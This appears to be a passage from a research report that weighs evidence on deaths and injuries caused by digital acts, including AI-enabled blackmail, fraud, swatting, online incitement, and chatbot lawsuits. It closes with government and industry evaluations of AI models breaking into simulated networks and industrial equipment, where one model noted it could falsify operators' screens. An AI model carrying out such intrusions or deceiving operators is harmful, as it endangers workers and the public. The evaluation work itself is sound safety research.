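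But blackmailers could bluff before they had AI. In Thorn's earlier survey, 13% of victims said someone had used AI to make a nude image of them, while 23% said the blackmailer had threatened to pass off a picture of someone else as theirs. A convincing fake probably frightens more people than a stranger's photograph, but the survey did not compare the two.

The New Zealand deaths allow another rough comparison between blackmail with and without AI. Police believe the woman who contacted the Auckland man was an AI-generated persona, but there is no report of AI in the 18-year-old's case the year before. The approach, the demand for money and the time between the threat and the death were similar in both cases. Two cases are too few to measure uplift, but they show that this kind of blackmail can lead to death without AI.

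The speed of the crime is also ambiguous evidence of AI use. In late 2023 NCMEC noticed that the blackmail of children was getting much faster, according to Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025). AI could explain this, because a model can keep up many conversations at once. But Gavin Guffey's blackmailer made his first demand as soon as he had a picture, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Criminals also share ready-made scripts, which could explain the speed too. AP easily found a dozen TikTok accounts promoting scripts and other tools for scams.

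The largest published figure for AI's role is misleading. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. Those reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. About 182,000 others involved people who possessed AI-made abuse images or had made or tried to make them. NCMEC does not say how many of these people went on to threaten a child.

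### Cyberbullying

Researchers study online bullying by comparing young people who have experienced it with others, because most cases involve no ransom and no single moment of crisis. The 2018 review *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* pooled ten studies of attempted suicide with about 85,500 participants. The odds of an attempt were 2.57 times as high among victims of cyberbullying as among non-victims (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 3.90). If 5 in 100 young people who were not bullied had attempted suicide, this ratio would imply about 12 in 100 among victims. The odds of self-harm were 2.35 times as high among victims.

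The results behind these averages varied widely. About 94% of the variation between the self-harm studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the risk in a given school or country could be much higher or lower than the average. Five of the articles in the review found no significant association.

The association also does not establish that cyberbullying caused the attempts. Some of the distress may have come first, since a depressed teenager may spend more time online or attract bullies by seeming isolated. Violence at home could make a child both easier to bully and more likely to attempt suicide. Children bullied online are often bullied at school too, so a survey that measures only online bullying will overstate its effect.

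Results for bullies strengthen this doubt. *Risk and Protective Factors of Self-harm and Suicidality in Adolescents*, a 2024 review of earlier reviews, reports that young people who bully others, online or offline, have 2.62 times the usual odds of suicidal behaviour, compared with 2.78 to 3.26 times for victims of bullying in general. If bullies are at almost as much risk as their victims, part of the association probably comes from troubles the two groups share. The figures also don't indicate that bullying online is more dangerous than bullying in person.

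*Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences* (Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues, 2024) brought together 56 meta-analyses with a median sample of more than 53,000 people. Samples that large make chance an unlikely explanation for the link between bullying and poor mental health, but however large the sample, something else could still be causing both. Studies that follow the same children for years, and measure their mental health before the bullying starts, are better evidence of whether bullying harms mental health.

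School bullies can now also use AI to make fake nude images of other pupils. Apps that digitally undress a person now need only one photograph, according to Mint's *AI supercharges deepfake nudes*. At a middle school in Massachusetts, a boy faked a nude image of a girl and sent it to other pupils, who shared screenshots in the corridors. In Thorn's later survey, 4% of teenagers said someone had made such an image of them, and 2% admitted making one of somebody else. The studies in the 2018 review all predate these apps, so its odds ratios may not apply to victims of faked nudes.

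### False emergency calls

"Swatting" means reporting an invented shooting or hostage-taking so that armed police rush to someone's home. It is dangerous because officers arrive expecting a killer. In 2017, a hoax call sent police to the Kansas home of Andrew Finch, 28, where an officer shot and killed him. A US attorney quoted by ABC 17 News said the officer fired when Finch dropped his hands while officers were telling him to raise them.

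Finch's death is probably the first from such a hoax call. By early 2024, at least one other innocent person had died, of a heart attack, and many more had been injured, according to The Week (2024). The FBI logged more than 550 attempts in roughly its first eight months of counting, which began in May 2023. The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year* calls this a likely undercount, since US schools alone received more than 770 hoax calls in 2023. Most police responses end without force, and two known deaths among so many calls suggest that the risk per call is low, although each call sends armed officers to confront someone who doesn't know why they have come.

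Cause is easier to establish for swatting deaths than for cyberbullying, because the police would not have been at the door without the hoax call. The officer's decision to shoot is also a cause, so training officers to doubt unverified calls could prevent deaths even if nobody catches the callers.

Some swatting callers now use synthetic voices. An account called Torswats sold swatting calls and posted recordings that Motherboard linked to several real incidents. The calls led to lockdowns, searches and armed responses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*. Nobody has identified the voice tool, and ordinary text-to-speech software might have been enough. A synthetic voice disguises the caller and lets one person make many calls without speaking. Neither of the two known deaths has any reported link to a synthetic voice.

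### Fraud victims

Fraud can injure people through shame, poverty and stress. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, a 2025 paper, lists depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts or behaviour among the effects researchers have reported in victims. Much of this research relies on interviews or surveys conducted after the loss, so it cannot show how many victims would have been ill anyway.

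Evidence about older victims is limited. *Psychological Distress and Interventions for Older Victims of Crime* found four interview studies, all about fraud. One observed distress only in people who had lost a great deal of money, but another found that the fraudster's malice hurt victims more than the financial loss. Victims who blamed themselves felt shame, but people cheated by a pension provider they had trusted were mostly angry.

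Fraud victims also differ from other people before they lose any money. Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022), in *A Moment's Notice*, surveyed Americans for AARP, an organisation for older people. Victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for others. If stress makes people both easier to deceive and more likely to become ill, simply comparing victims' health with other people's will exaggerate the effect of the fraud. A stronger study would compare victims with people who had similar troubles and were targeted in the same way but did not pay.

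AI weakens some of the checks people use to protect themselves. AP describes a video in which a scammer used AI to look like an American soldier during a call with a woman. Delighted, she told him that at least she now knew he was real. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*, a caller in Missouri in July 2026 imitated a woman's voice and claimed she had been kidnapped, but police found her safe and her family paid nothing.

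### Violence inside scam compounds

Some of the worst physical harm from online fraud falls on people forced to commit it. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia lure workers with false job offers, lock them in guarded compounds and force them to defraud strangers. In February 2026, the UN Human Rights Office documented torture, sexual abuse, forced abortions and food deprivation in these operations (*UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres*, 2026).

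*UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that at least 300,000 people work in the region's scam operations, and cites an estimate that puts the industry's global revenue at about $64 billion a year. The UN based its findings on detailed interviews with survivors and on other sources. Such interviews are good evidence that the violence happens and of how it happens, but they cannot show what share of the workers have suffered it.

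Digital acts lead to these injuries indirectly. Guards beat workers because fraud is profitable, not because any particular message reached its target. AI could therefore increase or reduce the violence. Gangs may need fewer captives if models write the messages, but they may want more if models make each captive more productive. The UN findings do not show which effect is larger.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

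In sextortion cases, it is often clear that online extortion led to the injury but doubtful whether AI played a role. In lawsuits over chatbots, everyone agrees that an AI system took part in the conversation, but they dispute whether it caused the harm.

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first US state to sue over chatbot harm to children, accusing the company behind Character.AI of leading them to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Its complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to die by suicide.

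On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. The states allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm, reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence, and that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. In August, OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide.

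Private plaintiffs have filed dozens more cases. The family of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The Miami Herald reports that relatives of victims of a mass shooting in Canada allege that OpenAI knew of the attacker's plans eight months earlier and did not warn police. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI has denied that its products are connected to the Florida allegations.

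Even a victory for the states might not settle what caused the deaths. Their consumer protection claims concern what OpenAI told the public, so a court could find that the company misled people without deciding whether a conversation led to a suicide. Courts are more likely to examine that question in the private cases, because the chat logs record what the user asked and how the model replied.

The logs need to be compared with ordinary chatbot use among young people. In Thorn's later survey, 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, and 31% of those users had asked one for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, we would expect many young people who died by suicide to have used one, and some to have told it about their troubles. Lawsuits would also miss any users whom a chatbot dissuaded from suicide, because their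 families have no reason to sue. Chatbot messages encouraging suicide are much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to a death than the fact that the person used it.

### Many deaths without a mass-casualty event

Almost none of these harms could meet this report's definition of a mass-casualty event, because each victim is hurt separately. The exception is the alleged help with mass shootings, where one user could injure more than 50 people. Threats and rumours can also set off group violence, which the next section covers. For the other harms, the concern is the total number of people hurt each year.

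Suppose, as an illustration, that losing money to a scam leads to one extra suicide for every 100,000 victims. Williams and colleagues estimated that 33 million Americans lost money to a scam in a year, though not all of those scams were online.

33,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 330 extra deaths a year

Nobody has measured this rate, and the true one could easily be ten times higher or lower. The table also uses a hypothetical figure of one fifth for the share of victims who would not have lost money without AI. About 18 in every 100,000 American adults die by suicide each year, so we would expect roughly 6,000 suicides a year among 33 million people even without any scams.

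| Assumed extra deaths per victim | Extra deaths a year | Increase over the 6,000 expected | Deaths due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 33 | 0.55% | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 330 | 5.5% | 66 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,300 | 55% | 660 |

The estimated number of deaths therefore ranges from fewer than in a bad coach crash to more than the estimated toll of Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico. Deaths depend as much on the number of victims as on the death rate among victims so, as with hospital attacks, AI could double the deaths by doubling the number of victims.

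Researchers could test the highest rate fairly easily. Among 100,000 victims followed for a year, we would expect about 18 suicides if fraud had no effect and 28 at the highest rate, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The middle rate would add only one death, so a study would need about seven million victims to distinguish the effect from chance. It would also have to account for the stress that many victims were under before the fraud. Fraud could cause hundreds of suicides every year without visibly changing national suicide figures.

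## Studies of online rumour, incitement and collective violence

Unlike blackmail, which targets one person, a rumour that strangers are stealing children can bring a whole village into the street. Online content that stirs many people to act at once can lead to mass casualties. In Myanmar, thousands of people died in 2017 after years of hate speech on Facebook, though it is hard to determine how many would have died without it.

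### Myanmar

On 25 August 2017, insurgents from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, killed 12 members of the security forces. Within hours, the army began attacking Rohingya villages across the north of Rakhine State, shooting people as they fled and burning others in their homes. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) called an estimate by Médecins Sans Frontières of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. The organisation's surveys in refugee camps put violent deaths in the first month alone at 6,700 or more. A year later, nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh.

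The army planned and led this violence, so most of the killers were soldiers acting under a single command rather than civilians reacting to online posts. The army began moving troops and equipment into the area in early August, before the insurgents attacked. Some local civilians joined in, mostly by looting and burning, but the UN mission concluded that the army had organised them too, based on how they were equipped and directed. The mission called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide.

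Hatred of the Rohingya was easy to find on Facebook. Amnesty International quotes one post, online since 2013, that urged people to fight them as Hitler had fought the Jews, and another that called them non-human. During the killings, the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army called the "Bengali problem", meaning the Rohingya, an "unfinished job" on his own page. The army also posted under other names. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 pages from July to December 2017. The UN investigators found that the army was behind dozens of seemingly unrelated pages, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

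Official accounts of Facebook's contribution to violence in Myanmar are more cautious than the headlines about them. In March 2018 the chair of the UN fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Time. In its final report six months later, the mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to actual violence, and asked for an independent examination of that question.

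The assessment that Facebook commissioned did not establish how many deaths online incitement caused in Myanmar either. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), by a non-profit consultancy, drew on company documents and interviews with about 60 people in or concerned with Myanmar. BSR wrote that a minority of users were trying to use Facebook to incite offline violence, but stressed that its work was not a fact-finding mission. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, responded for the company, agreeing that it had not been "doing enough" to prevent such use. News outlets treated this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on an international law blog, argues that the assessment itself gives a different impression. Failing to stop people from inciting violence is a serious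 fault, but Facebook's admission does not show how many deaths resulted.

Earlier violence in the same state suggests that such violence did not require Facebook. In 2012, when very few people in Myanmar had internet access, two waves of attacks killed at least 192 people, by the government's count. The UN mission traced them to a months-long hate campaign that political parties and monks had run through publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. Facebook may still have made the 2017 killings worse by helping the army recruit civilians or by making the public more willing to tolerate what soldiers were doing, but nobody has measured either effect.

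### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Economists have come closer to measuring such an effect in Germany, where attacks were smaller but much more numerous. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) covers 3,335 incidents against refugees between January 2015 and February 2017. Two thirds were damage to refugees' homes or other property, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. About a million refugees had recently arrived, and the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had more Facebook followers than any other German party.

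A simple comparison of towns with more and less Facebook use would be misleading, because they differ in many other ways. Müller and Schwarz instead asked whether attacks rose more steeply in some towns than in others when online hostility rose across the whole country. For each of 4,466 municipalities, they counted people active on the AfD's page as a share of the population. For each of 111 weeks, they counted posts on that page containing the German word for refugee. They then estimated β in a model that, in simplified form, is:

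attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD page users × national refugee posts) + town effect + week effect

The town and week effects control for anything permanent about a town, such as an old neo-Nazi scene, and anything that affects every town equally in a given week, such as a terrorist attack in the news. The estimate therefore measures how much more attacks rise in towns with many users than in other towns during weeks with many posts. When the number of posts went from one standard deviation below average to one above, attacks rose more in a town with many AfD page users (one standard deviation above average) than in a typical town, by about 35% of the average attack rate.

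The absolute effect is small, at one additional incident per 10,000 refugees about every 77 weeks, and the incident would probably be damage to a building.

Support for the AfD could still explain the link between Facebook activity and anti-refugee attacks. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) proposes that towns with many party members have more of both, and that both increase in tense times. Müller and Schwarz partly answer this objection, since they found that the AfD's vote share did not predict the same rise in attacks. But vote share doesn't measure how many activists a town has, and a few dozen activists could affect the number of attacks more than thousands of voters.

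Müller and Schwarz also replaced the AfD page with the German page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, whose fans have no obvious politics, and found similar results. Commentators laughed at this. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the only aim was to gauge ordinary Facebook use. The idea is reasonable, but it relies on small samples, since the researchers could locate an average of only eight AfD page users and five Nutella fans per town.

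Müller and Schwarz used outages to test whether Facebook spreads the hostility that leads to attacks. If it does, the link between posts and attacks should disappear when people can't use Facebook. They identified 313 cases in which a town had a severe internet outage for a week, and eight weeks with major Facebook outages across Germany. The link disappeared in both. Attacks were about 70% below average during the internet outages and 40% below average in the weeks with Facebook outages.

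These falls look too large. The researchers told The New York Times that Facebook drove about a tenth of anti-refugee violence, according to Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018). If so, even a full week without Facebook should prevent only about a tenth of the attacks, and Facebook's outages usually last hours. Those eight weeks may have been quieter for other reasons. The evidence from internet outages is weak because the sample is small. An average town had an incident only about once in 150 weeks, so 313 weeks of outages would normally contain about two incidents. A broader definition of an outage gave similar results, but it covered only about 1,200 town-weeks, or eight expected incidents.

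When the researchers assigned outages at random, 3 to 5% of the invented outages gave results at least as strong as the real ones did, so chance is an unlikely explanation but still a realistic one. Techdirt also reports complaints that the estimated effect had fallen from 50% to 35% between drafts, and that the statistician Dean Eckles found it suspicious that every robustness check supported the conclusion.

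Later work adds some support. The journal version, Müller and Schwarz's *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), kept the outage design. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that a German law against online hate speech reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. In the United States, Müller and Schwarz linked Twitter use to anti-Muslim hate crimes, and *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, by Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues, confirmed the main result. But Müller and Schwarz worked on all the original studies, and repeating a calculation cannot show that its assumptions are right. The German evidence makes it likely that Facebook caused some attacks, but it does not show whether it caused a tenth of them or a hundredth. The researchers themselves say that social media spreads hatred that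 comes from other sources rather than creating it.

### Mobs in India and riots in Britain

The link between a message and a death is easier to see in the Indian mob killings of 2017 and 2018. Rumours spread on WhatsApp that gangs were coming to kidnap children. One widely shared video, which showed a man on a motorcycle snatching a child, came from a Pakistani child-safety film. Someone had cut off the ending, in which the actor returns the child. The data-journalism site IndiaSpend counted 33 people killed in 69 attacks between January 2017 and early July 2018. In late June 2018, a mob in Tripura killed a man whom the authorities had hired to tour villages with a loudspeaker and tell people the rumours were false. A few days later, on 1 July, villagers in Maharashtra beat five travelling men to death after one of them spoke to a girl.

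In these cases the crowd often acted on the specific claim in the messages, so the rumour was probably a necessary cause of many of the deaths. But such rumours can lead crowds to kill or maim people without WhatsApp. In 1994, a crowd in Guatemala beat an American tourist into a coma because of a rumour that foreigners were stealing children for their organs. Each of the Indian attacks had far fewer than 50 victims, since a village mob usually stops after killing the strangers it has caught.

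On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls and wounded ten other people at a dance class in Southport, England. The killer was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents, but within hours social media users were claiming that he was a Muslim asylum seeker and giving him an invented name. The next evening, a crowd attacked a mosque and the police guarding it, and riots followed in more than two dozen towns. The riots killed nobody but injured about 300 police officers. On 4 August, rioters near Rotherham started a fire at a hotel with about 200 people inside, mostly asylum seekers. If the fire had taken hold, it could easily have caused mass casualties.

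The false name probably explains why the first crowd chose a mosque, but it explains the later riots less well, because the worst violence came after a judge let the media name the real attacker on 1 August. England's police inspectorate found no conclusive evidence that any one group had organised the disorder. Online calls to riot were not enough by themselves. On 7 August, after a list of dozens of new targets had circulated on Telegram, few rioters appeared, while thousands of police and counter-protesters turned out. By then, courts had already begun jailing people for the previous week's riots.

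### The methanol poisonings in Iran

People can also die because of a false belief without anyone becoming violent. Between 20 February and 7 April 2020, alcohol poisoning killed 728 people in Iran, according to the national coroner's authority, compared with 66 the previous year. Rumours had spread that drinking alcohol protected against COVID-19. Alcohol is illegal for most Iranians, and bootleg alcohol sometimes contains methanol, which can blind or kill. Some of the victims clearly acted on the rumour. Journalists reported that a five-year-old boy went blind after his parents gave him methanol as a remedy.

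Misinformation almost certainly did not cause all of Iran's methanol deaths during the pandemic, although many accounts say it did. National death counts do not record why each person drank, and Iranians also buy bootleg alcohol to get drunk. An outbreak in 2018, before the pandemic, killed dozens of people. The pandemic may also have made the supply more dangerous, because hospitals and households suddenly wanted ethanol for disinfectant and bootleggers could bleach the warning dye out of industrial methanol.

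The rumour could have caused a mass-casualty event even if most victims had never heard it. There were about 660 more deaths than the previous year's 66. If the rumour led to a tenth of those additional deaths, it led to about 66, and if it led to half, about 330. Both figures are above 50, although a court might not treat seven weeks of poisonings across a country as one event.

### Whether AI-made content adds to the danger

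Creating these rumours did not require AI. The Southport name was a few words of text, the Indian video was an edited clip, and the Iranian cure could be described in one sentence. In Myanmar and Germany, Facebook's algorithms ranked what users saw, which is a different use of AI from writing a post or faking a voice. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that this ranking had spread anti-Rohingya hatred.

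AI-made content has preceded some disorder. In November 2023, faked audio appeared to capture London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, dismissing Remembrance weekend in favour of a pro-Palestinian march. Khan later said it had nearly led to serious disorder. Hours after the Southport murders, an account on X posted an AI-generated image of bearded men with knives chasing a crying child.

The strongest case of AI-made content contributing to collective violence is from Indonesia. In August 2025, a video spread in which the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. Her ministry said it was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. On 31 August, looters ransacked her house. But Indonesians were already protesting about lawmakers' allowances, and a police vehicle had run over and killed a motorcycle-taxi driver three days earlier. Looters also attacked the homes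 of several members of parliament who had angered the public with things they had actually said and done. The fake may have led looters to target the minister's house, but it did not start the riots. No mass-casualty event appears to have been caused mainly by AI-made content.

To see what AI would have to change, suppose 100 people receive a rumour, and in each of ten rounds a fixed share of new readers forward it, each to the same number of new people.

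| Change | People first reached | Share who forward it | People each forwards it to | Total readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy forwarding | 100 | 10% | 20 | About 205,000 |
| Forwarding limit | 100 | 10% | 5 | About 200 |
| Limit, ten times the volume | 1,000 | 10% | 5 | About 2,000 |
| Limit, more convincing rumour | 100 | 25% | 5 | About 4,300 |

With the limit in place, each reader brings in an average of only half a new reader, so the rumour dies out. Sending ten times as many messages brings only ten times as many readers. A more convincing rumour is more dangerous, because each reader brings in an average of 1.25 others and the audience keeps growing. AI would therefore matter most if it made people more willing to pass a message on, a question that the persuasion trials in the next section partly address.

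The cases suggest that a lack of content seldom limited violence. The AfD's page averaged 84 posts about refugees a week, which one person could write in a day. Distribution and attention seem scarcer. In Germany, the link between posts and attacks weakened during the European football championship, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, when other news drew people's attention. In July 2018, WhatsApp limited Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. Police were also making arrests, so the limit's effect is hard to isolate, and kidnapping rumours set off new attacks in northern India in 2019 while it was still in force.

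Misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI were overblown because false stories are already plentiful and most people see few of them, since they aren't looking for them. The number of deaths depends even more on the attackers' organisation and weapons. The Indian mobs had sticks and stones and killed a few people at a time, while Myanmar's army had rifles, aircraft and a chain of command.

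AI's ability to save labour and time and to fabricate pretexts for violence is a stronger reason for concern than the number of fakes it can produce. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on the Myanmar army's online operation. A model could now do much of that writing, in several languages, for a smaller army or a militia that couldn't spare the staff. Speed matters after an attack like the one in Southport, when a crowd may gather before the police can name a suspect. A convincing fake could also give an armed group the pretext it was waiting for. In each case AI would be helping people who were already prepared to hurt others, so it is likely to add most to the death toll where such people are organised and armed.

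Platforms can also use AI to detect hate speech. In late 2017, Facebook's systems and staff found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before a user reported it. Warofka put the share at 63% a year later, when the company was extending its use of AI to detect violent and dehumanising comments. Better detection helps only if the company acts on what it finds. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, recently monitored more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Half of those on Facebook disappeared during the monitoring, but most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them.

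## Experiments on what AI systems can do

Investigators could seldom tell what AI had contributed to the attacks, threats and rumours described so far. Experiments can isolate its contribution because researchers choose the model, set the task and record what happens. Most experiments test whether a model can get into a network or take control of the equipment on it, which are the first two steps from a digital act to an injury.

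### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds practice networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests the initial break-in.

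Models have improved quickly at these exercises. Early in 2026, AISI compared models with the same budget for each: 10 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, even the best models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

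In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

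AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a business doing sensitive commercial research, not that of a power company, and has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

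| Exercise | Model | Results published | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
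| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* provides the counts for the two Astra models, which leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. The improvement on Zero Energy is much too large to be luck. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weaker evidence, since two equally good models would often differ by three successes over ten attempts.

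Costs are falling too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need to do them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the test could no longer measure them properly. The test includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

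These networks were easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The two earlier ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and a standard Windows protection. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. A real plant would have operators on shift and perhaps safety devices with no connection to the network, and AISI has not reported testing a model against either.

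Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. Both views can be true because many companies are less secure than the simulated one.

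Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had no success against the fully hardened targets.

### Tests on machinery

The consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton has gone further than AISI by testing AI on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices including controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. Two unnamed models met all eight of the company's objectives, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). In one run, a model breached the outer network and was acting inside the control network just over 16 minutes later. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it.

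Some safeguards worked, at least for a while. A controller rejected a command to stop, and a setting on a motor prevented a model from starting it remotely, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The models often found another way. They mostly used ordinary commands and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, but they completed in one run work that used to take several specialists days.

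The models needed human approval before exploiting a flaw or moving anything, so the tests show that AI can do the technical work but not that it would have caused a physical effect on its own. One model wrote that it could make operators' screens show false readings, as Stuxnet did. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model inferred it could do this and that the test did not deceive a real operator. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the equipment, and nobody has independently repeated the tests.

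Planning an attack seems to be easier than carrying one out. Frenos, an industrial security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water, power and other industrial systems. The top three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But only 18 to 32% succeeded completely, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. The rate of complete success is the better guide to whether a plan would work, because a single missing step can make an attack on a plant fail.

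None of these tests broke a machine. The best proof that a digital command can do so is the Aurora test, which the Idaho National Laboratory ran for the US government in March 2007, long before current AI. Researchers sent commands over a network to a 27-ton diesel generator, which shook, smoked and threw off parts, some landing about 25 metres away. The generator was unusable within about three minutes, including several pauses to inspect the damage.

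Nobody was hurt because nobody was standing near the generator, but the same command could have killed a mechanic working beside it. The researchers also knew the machine well and could prepare it for the test, while an intruder would have to learn about an unfamiliar site and get past any protection its engineers had installed. Aurora shows that control of a machine can be enough to destroy it, and the Booz Allen tests show that AI can obtain control of some machines. No published test has combined these steps by having an AI model break into a plant and wreck equipment.

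### People with and without AI

RAND, a research institute, ran a randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 to measure how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people attempted tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, half of them with AI tools.

The trial found no statistically significant uplift, but a trial of this size can easily miss a useful improvement. If 30% of people could complete a task without AI and 45% could with it, a comparison of two groups of 78 would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

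The tools have also changed since then. In June 2026, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concluded that beginners could carry out cyberattacks with agents available in April, because an agent can write and run the necessary programs itself. RAND also saw one model build on a break-in that another had left unfinished, which saved time and money. If real attackers can do this too, an organisation that only partly repairs the damage from one attack may make the next one cheaper.

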